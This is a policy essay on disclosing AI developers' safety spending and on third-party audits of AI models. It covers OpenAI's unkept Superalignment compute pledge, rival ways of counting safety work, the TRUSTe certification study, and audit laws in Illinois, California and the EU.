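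In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" and set itself four years to solve the problem. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it.

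*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly after he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

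Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told the New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

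It is hard to tell from these figures whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team would have been due 20 units in its first year on the first reading, 5 on the second and 1 or 2 on the third.

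The percentages also have different bases. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown since. If it had doubled to 200 units, 2 per cent would be 4 units, which is nearly enough for the second reading. This does little to excuse OpenAI, which dissolved the team long before the fourth year and, by Murati's reported account, never had a realistic plan. But it shows that nobody can check a pledge without a stated base, period and schedule.

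OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, so it probably knew the team's share. If it had published that figure each time, outsiders could have noticed the shortfall by the end of 2023. They learned of it from anonymous sources after the team was disbanded. Testing GPT-4 would not have revealed the shortfall, because the team was working on future systems.

### What counts as safety work

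Suppose a developer uses 2 per cent of its compute for alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue the goals people intend. It uses another 3 per cent for evaluation, 5 per cent for safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and 2 per cent for monitoring misuse. It can honestly report that 2 per cent of its compute goes to safety if it counts only alignment research, or 12 per cent if it counts all four activities.

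The developer in the example can get a still higher figure by leaving inference out of its total compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI companies, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. If the developer divides its compute in the same way, its 12 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The highest figure is then ten times the lowest, though the developer does the same work in each case.

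Safety training is the hardest item to classify. Developers often have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The same training run can make the model more useful and less likely to give dangerous advice, so there may be no separate safety compute to measure. Even the proposal by Moreira Tomei and colleagues, which lists post-training and safety work as separate items, describes post-training as including safety audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

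Staff figures have the same problem. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Security work may stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, and privacy work protects customers, but reliability work can mean just keeping the service running. Also, 150 engineers would supply 7,800 staff-weeks if they stayed a full year, but only 1,950 if they returned to their products after three months.

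A company and its critics may not recognise the same categories of safety work. The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, which is work to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied that existential safety was not a thing.

Common definitions would remove much of the difficulty. Developers would report each kind of work separately, so a reader interested only in alignment research could find the 2 per cent. Training that serves both purposes would have its own line instead of being divided by guesswork. A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) already contains usable rules for counting staff. Under these rules, companies count each person once, by the team they mainly work for, and distinguish the immediate safety of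 products from longer-term research. The boundaries would still be somewhat arbitrary, as they are in accounting, but the figures would be useful because every developer would use the same boundaries.

### A target of one third

In the 2023 paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's 2025 spending on research compute would be about $1.4 billion, excluding staff.

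The proposal goes further than disclosure by setting a minimum, which a developer can't satisfy just by reporting that it does very little. But nobody knows how to calculate the right share, which must depend on how dangerous the models are and how much useful safety work there is to do. The phrase "safety and ethical use" is also broad enough to include most of the disputed categories.

A target gives developers a strong reason to relabel their work. The developer that reports 12 per cent needs another 21 points to reach a target of a third. If it already uses that much compute to train its models to follow instructions, it could call this safety training, on the grounds that a model that follows instructions is easier to control, and meet the target without doing anything new.

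Audited figures are the best protection against this. An auditor with access to the developer's records could sample training runs and compare the purpose reported for each with the purpose engineers wrote down at the time. The auditor could also require the developer to recalculate earlier years whenever it changes a definition. If the new definition also raises last year's share from 12 to 33 per cent, readers can see that only the label has changed.

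Auditors can't do much about a definition that is too generous, so it is probably better to begin with disclosure and set a target later, if at all, when several years of figures have shown where the definitions fail. Developers would still be under some pressure to inflate their figures if newspapers published rankings, but less than if the law required a certain percentage.

### What the public data show

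Outsiders have tried to judge safety effort from what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine developers in the summer of 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts considered 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and support for outside researchers. No indicator measures a company's internal safety budget, staff or compute.

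The institute asked about staff in its survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of research without saying how many people worked on them. The institute also asked for the longest continuous access an outside tester had before release. Two companies said it was more than two weeks.

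Some funding for outside research is public. The index lists $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to an independent alignment fund and a Google DeepMind programme worth $5 million to $15 million a year. These sums show some support for outside work, but a company could fund outsiders generously while cutting its own teams, or do the reverse.

A low grade may therefore mean that a company does little safety work or that it publishes little about the work it does. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Its experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer the survey. One of the indicators behind the grade is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, which reflects its policy position as much as its safety effort.

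The number of published papers is another possible substitute, but it can rise while resources are cut, because papers often appear long after the work behind them and other teams write them too. The index counts 46 publications relevant to extreme risks from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI between 2023 and May 2026. OpenAI's count rose from two in 2023 to twelve in 2024, the year it dissolved the Superalignment team.

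*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of labs' published research that concerns safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model classify each by its title. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

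The Future of Life Institute nevertheless found that Anthropic's safety publications increased from seven in 2023 to twenty in 2025. Both results can be right, because the safety share falls when other publications grow faster. Finke suggests that Anthropic may have begun to write more about its products. Commenters on a forum copy of Finke's post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate website, which Finke's count left out.

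They also noted that developers keep most of their work on improving language models secret, so safety makes up a larger share of published research than of total research. Google DeepMind's many papers on other sciences have the opposite effect. Nobody can correct the percentages without knowing how much work is unpublished, and Finke warns that each item counts equally whether it took a week or a year. The count is a useful record of what companies choose to publish, but it can't be used to estimate what they spend.

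Company accounts come closer to what a disclosure would need. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish detailed financial documents when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI used these documents to break down the two companies' spending. For Anthropic it relied on press reports, and it calls the resulting figures somewhat speculative.

| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
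|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included in staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The data contain no separate figure for safety. Safety researchers' wages are included in the staff row and their experiments in the first row. The table does show that developers can separate research compute from inference when they have to. One percentage point of Anthropic's research compute is worth about $41 million, so the difference between reporting 2 and 12 per cent for safety would be about $410 million.

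### The economic case

A developer's customers bear part of the cost when its model fails. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing companies, for example travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice. With the model, each company's cost per unit of output is

a + b/n<sup>β</sup>,

where n is the effective number of safety-training examples, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the weight of accidents, and β is how quickly more examples reduce them. If β is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to halve the cost of accidents.

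Tsoy finds that the developer may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, because it receives only part of what its customers gain. Suppose extra safety training costs the developer $8 million and saves ten customers $1.5 million each, or $15 million in all. The training is worth doing, but if the customers pay the developer half of their savings in higher fees, it receives $7.5 million and loses $500,000.

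In Tsoy's model, customers know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate the fee. If they didn't know in this example, they would have no reason to pay more, and the developer would lose the whole $8 million. Disclosure could remove part of the problem by letting a developer charge for safety work that customers can't see, but the developer would still lose half a million. The model also covers only frequent, less serious failures, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks. A catastrophe could harm many people who never bought the AI system, so the developer would have even less chance of recovering the cost of preventing one.

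*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a rule on only one of the companies involved in a product can make the product less safe. In a simple version of the paper's model, a developer and a bank each add to a product's safety. Suppose the product earns 4 units of revenue for each unit of safety, the two companies share the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2.

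Now suppose a regulator requires the bank's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8. The developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the bank. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, because it still receives half of the revenue and has no costs. The bank's profit falls from 3 to 0.36, but it continues because a small profit is better than none. The rule was meant to improve the product's safety but has lowered it from 2 to 1.8. If the regulator also requires the developer to add at least 1 unit of safety, the level returns to 2.

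An assessor who tested only the bank's product would find that it met the rule. The developer's resource figures could show that the developer's contribution had fallen from 1 to 0, which is a good reason to ask for figures from both companies. But Laufer and colleagues' model supports disclosure only indirectly, because the rules in it are minimum levels of safety and the bank already sees what the developer has added before it acts. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that everyone can measure, which makes the problem much easier than it is in practice.

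Investors might respond to disclosure too. Moreira Tomei and colleagues calculate the value of an investment as

expected return − λ × variability of the return,

where λ is the investor's aversion to risk. They assume that λ depends on how much the company knows that the investor doesn't. Suppose an AI company has an expected return of $100 million, with a variability of $40 million, and a fully informed investor would use a λ of 0.5. The investment is then worth $80 million. An investor who lacks information and is too cautious might use 0.82 and value it at $67 million, while an overconfident one might use 0.30 and value it at $88 million.

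Disclosure would make it easier for the company to raise money in the first case and harder in the second. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that investors care less about risk when excitement about AI is high. If so, developers have the least reason to disclose voluntarily when investors most need the information, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. However, the formula covers only the investor's own risk, so it includes harm to other people only if the company has to pay for it.

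### Whether spending shows anything about safety

A developer can spend a lot on safety without making its models safer, for example by funding research that produces nothing useful or repeating tests its models always pass. Another developer may spend less because it has found a better method. If new software lets one evaluator do the work of two, a developer could cut its team from forty to twenty and test just as thoroughly.

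Comparing the share of spending that companies devote to safety is particularly unreliable, because some safety work costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. A set of tests that costs $3 million would be about 1 per cent of what MiniMax spent in nine months and 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic spent in a year. MiniMax would look thirty times as committed to safety, even if both companies had run the same tests.

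Trends within one company are more useful than comparisons between companies, because size, methods and definitions usually vary less from year to year than from company to company. If a developer's testing falls from 520 staff-weeks per release to 208, a customer or regulator can ask why. The developer might answer that it has automated the work, and an assessor could check this by running the new software on models with known faults. If the software finds the faults as reliably as the old team did, the cut is harmless. A fall in resources is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not justify withdrawing a certificate on its own.

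A steady figure is weaker evidence than a falling one. A developer that has used 12 per cent of its compute for safety for three years may be doing good work or wasting it, and its models may have become dangerous enough to need more. Tests are needed to find out whether the work succeeds. Resource figures are mainly useful for catching a decline that the tests don't show, or a promise that the developer isn't keeping.

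### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to keep some of these figures from competitors. If a company reported each quarter what it spent on every stage of training, a rival could see that it had begun a very large training run and guess when the next model would appear. A sudden rise in spending on misuse monitoring might suggest that the company was about to release a tool that criminals would like to use.

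Moreira Tomei and colleagues answer by pointing to drug companies, which publish their research spending, trial methods and timetables while protecting the drugs themselves with patents. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a patent protects a drug even after its formula is public, while AI developers often protect their training methods by keeping them secret. The documents from MiniMax and Z.ai are perhaps better evidence. Z.ai revealed that research compute made up 59 per cent of its spending in the first half of 2025, and its rivals would have learned less from a single line for safety.

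A developer could also publish its figures six months late, as annual shares, or in broad bands such as 5 to 10 per cent. This would hide the timing of a training run but still reveal a large cut in safety resources. However, a 5 to 10 per cent band would hide a cut from 9.9 to 5.1 per cent.

Confidential reporting would allow much more detail, because the developer would give a regulator or auditor the full quarterly figures, including the staff-weeks for each release, and publish only a summary. With such reports, a regulator could have seen within months that the Superalignment team was receiving far less than 20 per cent. But most of the economic case for disclosure would not apply, because customers and investors can't respond to figures they don't see.

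The auditor could state publicly each year whether the developer had kept its pledges and whether its effort per release had risen or fallen by more than, say, a quarter, without publishing the amounts. The bank would then know that testing had been cut before the October release, and could ask for more evidence before switching to it.

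## Who would audit, with what access and what consequences

The bank can rely on an auditor's statement about confidential figures only if the auditor has the skill to question the figures and no strong reason to please the developer. The auditor could be a government body, a private firm or an outside evaluator who works inside the company, and each has different weaknesses.

### Who could do the work

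| | Government body | Private auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Takes no fee from the developer, but politicians may influence it | Depends on fees from the developer, which can hire someone else next year | Works every day with the people it assesses |
| Skill | Competes with AI companies for staff | Can specialise and bring in subcontractors | Knows one company's systems very well |
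| Speed | Depends on its staff and legal powers | Needs weeks or months for each audit | Can examine an update before release |
| Cost | Falls on taxpayers or on a levy | About $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit | Probably several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, commercial and non-profit, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and agility. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a government institute can have the expertise. But a government's greater advantage is that it can force a company to hand over its records.

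In 2004, TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, looked into complaints about a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. But the New York Attorney General later sued Gratis and found that it had sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy (Edelman, 2009, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*).

A newer idea is to embed evaluators inside AI companies, so that they can start work before a release. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

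But an embedded evaluator who spends years among a company's engineers may come to see things their way, or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people moving between the industry and auditing in either direction. A company could also end a voluntary arrangement with outside evaluators as easily as it could close an internal team. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft its ethics and society division. It would probably help to let the embedded evaluator collect the evidence and have a separate body decide on the certificate.

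### When the developer pays

TRUSTe earned a fee for every site it certified and nothing for a refusal. Edelman wanted to know whether its seal still told visitors anything. A seal is good news about a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each web form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million of the most visited sites with TRUSTe's membership list.

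Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. The pattern remained when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

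TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants never earned the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It could also have pointed out that its standard covered privacy and neither limited how much email a site sent nor banned bundled spyware. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have met TRUSTe's standard but failed SiteAdvisor's. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies in effect that visitors took the seal as a general sign of honesty. An AI certificate with a narrow scope could mislead people in the same way.

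Payment doesn't fully explain the result. A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, charged up to $7,000 a year, nearly as much as TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999, but only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy. The numbers are small, and chance would have produced three or fewer about one time in fourteen even if BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other sites. But BBBOnLine checked more, requiring a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

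But BBBOnLine, the careful scheme, did not win the market. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later stopped accepting new applicants. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. Edelman estimated that 3.4 per cent of them were untrustworthy, compared with none of the 28 sites it had certified in January 1998. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. Still, it suggests that a certifier can build a reputation on good early clients, and that worse clients can later benefit from it.

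The pressure could be stronger in AI because there are few clients. An auditor paid equally by five developers loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, and each re-certification gives them a chance to leave. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies.

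A stronger solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign each of them an auditor for several years, so that a developer couldn't replace its auditor after a bad report. Edelman suggests making negligent certifiers liable, because TRUSTe could largely ignore the consequences of its mistakes.

### What current laws and pledges require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that campaigners had wanted the same rule in California and New York, but neither state's law includes it.

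The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

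The ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove the main conflict of interest, because a developer can still pay the full fee for a critical report in 2028 and choose a more lenient auditor in 2029.

The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following the safety framework it wrote. The Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe, compare versions or check what the developer spends on safety.

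An update doesn't trigger a new audit either. As in California, a new or "substantially modified" model requires only a transparency report, and the developer defines in its own framework what counts as substantial. A developer that releases six models a year would publish up to six reports of its own for each outside audit.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the Illinois General Assembly and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that saved $1 million a month by skipping safety work would still be $9 million ahead after a year if it paid one $3 million penalty. The published report might cost it more than that in lost customers.

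SB 813, a new California law, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending these organizations, for instance over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The law does not require anyone to hire an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, a companion law requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. CIO Dive reports that this comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

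Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, so they may have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any. SB 813 has no rule on when an auditor should return after an update.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for one violation in Illinois. The Commission can use these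 powers after a model is updated, but it doesn't have to.

At the federal level in the United States, the commitments are voluntary. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. Neither the accord nor the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI give anyone the power to compel a company to have an update audited.

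### What the auditor needs to see

| Task | Access |
|---|---|
| Repeat a certification | The current snapshot with its system prompt, filters, tools and settings, and the developer's own test results |
| Compare two versions | The old and new snapshots, running during the same period, and the settings of each |
| Decide whether a change was material | The full change log, including changes to hidden prompts, filters and routing |
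| Confirm that customers get the tested version | Server records, or a code computed from the model's files |
| Check safety-resource figures | Payroll, spending and computing records, and engineers' notes on the purpose of each training run |

An ordinary API account gives the auditor access to the current snapshot and sometimes an older one. For almost everything else, the auditor needs the developer's consent or a legal right to access. Any internal test results the auditor receives should include failed and abandoned tests, because a developer that runs a test five times and reports only the best result will make its system look better than it is.

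Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. For example, a criminal who obtained the exact rules of a safety filter could word requests to get past it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that outsiders may not read. The auditor would then have to check the summariser, particularly if the developer had built it.

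The Illinois Act gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may forbid the auditor from taking notes or keeping copies. This restriction is tolerable in a single audit, but it becomes a serious problem when comparing versions, because the auditor in 2029 needs the detailed results from 2028. The developer could store those results while the auditor keeps only a hash of them, which would reveal any later alteration.

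### Contracts that restrict testing

An uninvited researcher may break a provider's terms of service just by measuring its model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied restrict benchmarking or have terms that may discourage it. Cohere, which ranked second for openness in their study, forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

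In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the episode doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way. Providers have a legitimate interest in these clauses, because a competitor could use a model's answers to train a copy of it. But an independent tester can't be sure how a provider will interpret a vague clause, and may decide not to publish an unflattering result.

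Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, for auditors who follow established good practice.

If the protection excluded testing for commercial purposes, it would leave out a private auditor whom the bank or its insurer had hired to check the developer's claims. Requiring testers to notify the provider after a test would be better than requiring notice beforehand, which would let the provider prepare. The protection would also have to cover the tester's account, because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need access to the model to test it.

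### What happens when a system fails

Suppose the bank's chatbot comes up for renewal and gives 60 wrong answers in 10,000, ten more than the limit. Customers ask it 5,000 questions a day, so it gives about 30 wrong answers a day when the standard would allow 25. If the assessor gives the bank two weeks to correct the fault, customers will receive about 70 more wrong answers than the standard allows. The bank can accept that if it warns its staff and corrects the mistakes it finds.

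A correction period is much less suitable if the chatbot reveals another customer's balance once in 10,000 questions, because two weeks would mean about seven breaches of privacy. The bank could instead limit the chatbot's use by switching off the tool that looks up accounts, while still letting customers ask about fees.

Returning to the last certified version is the best response when an update caused the fault and the developer has kept the old version running. The assessor should first check which security fixes customers would lose.

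Suspension makes sense when nobody can isolate the fault or when the harm is severe. For the bank, it means longer telephone queues. In a hospital, where staff may rely on a system's alarms, switching it off could injure patients. Before issuing the first certificate, an assessor should therefore ask for a plan to manage without the system.

Certifiers may be reluctant to revoke a certificate, which is their heaviest penalty. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked two certificates in its first ten years. TRUSTe also handled 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. An assessor who can impose a short deadline or restrict one feature has less reason to overlook a moderate fault, provided the certificate states in advance which response follows each kind of failure.

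Where no law requires a certificate, a supplier can keep selling its product after the certificate is suspended. Customers can give certificates force through their contracts, so that the bank may leave without penalty if its supplier's certificate lapses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems and to make frontier developers carry insurance for AI risks. Courts could add some pressure too, because under SB 813 an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case.

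### Models that people have already downloaded

These sanctions work only if somebody can change or switch off the system. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in March with a valid certificate, and 50,000 people download them. In October an auditor finds that a simple trick makes the model help with cyberattacks. The developer can remove the download page, and companies that host the model can stop offering it, but the copies on private computers will keep working, and their owners can also train away the safeguards.

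Withdrawing an open-weight model's certificate would warn careful users but would not stop anyone who wanted to use the model for an attack. Abraham and Bucknall accept that their proposals apply most directly to models that a provider hosts. For open-weight models, the demanding assessment has to come before release, and it should cover what the model can do after an attacker has removed its safeguards.

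Re-certification is still useful for products that companies build on such models. If the bank runs its chatbot on a downloaded model, it controls that copy and can replace it when an assessor finds a fault. Comparing versions is also easier, because the old version remains available after the developer stops supporting it, nobody can silently change the bank's copy, and any auditor with enough computing power can repeat the tests.

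### Whether mandatory audits favour large firms

An audit costs roughly the same whatever the developer earns. A limited audit costing $300,000 to $600,000 would take about 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, and 6 to 12 per cent from one that earns $5 million. Large companies can also spare people to influence the rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and a start-up with twenty employees will find it harder to send an engineer.

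Illinois avoids most of the direct cost by exempting companies below its revenue threshold, but this also exempts any small company that releases a dangerous model. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on a model's abilities and pay part of the cost for small developers. Reusing audits would also reduce costs. SB 813 requires the agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and the Illinois Act allows a developer to comply through an equivalent federal rule if the state has recognised one.

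A certificate may even help small firms to compete. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that buyers who can't tell safe systems from imitations discount everybody's claims equally. A well-known developer can rely on its reputation, but an unknown one needs other proof, which a credible certificate could provide. This would work only if small firms can afford the certificate and assessors are willing to refuse one to a famous client.

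### Whether audits create false confidence

Critics can reply that a weak audit is worse than none because people relax once they see a certificate. Suppose 80 per cent of systems are safe, and an auditor passes 95 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. A certificate then raises the chance that a system is safe only from 80 to 81 per cent, so a bank that took it as proof would be mistaken. If the auditor passed only 30 per cent of the unsafe systems, the chance would rise to 93 per cent.

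Many buyers couldn't tell these auditors apart. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. They also warn that companies may aim only to meet a minimum standard.

Edelman's study supports this worry, but part of his explanation applies only to voluntary schemes. Websites chose whether to apply for a seal, and the untrustworthy ones had the most to gain from one. If every large developer must be audited, the bad ones can't be over-represented among applicants. They can still look for a lenient auditor, so who chooses the auditor matters more when audits are compulsory.

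Clear labels would prevent some of the misunderstanding. SB 813 requires the agency to state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A certificate could also state its date, the version it covers and the properties that nobody tested. Regulators could publish how often each auditor fails a client and how many serious incidents follow at the companies it passes. This would give buyers some evidence about the auditor as well as the developer, although serious incidents may be too rare for the incident counts to be very informative in the first few years.
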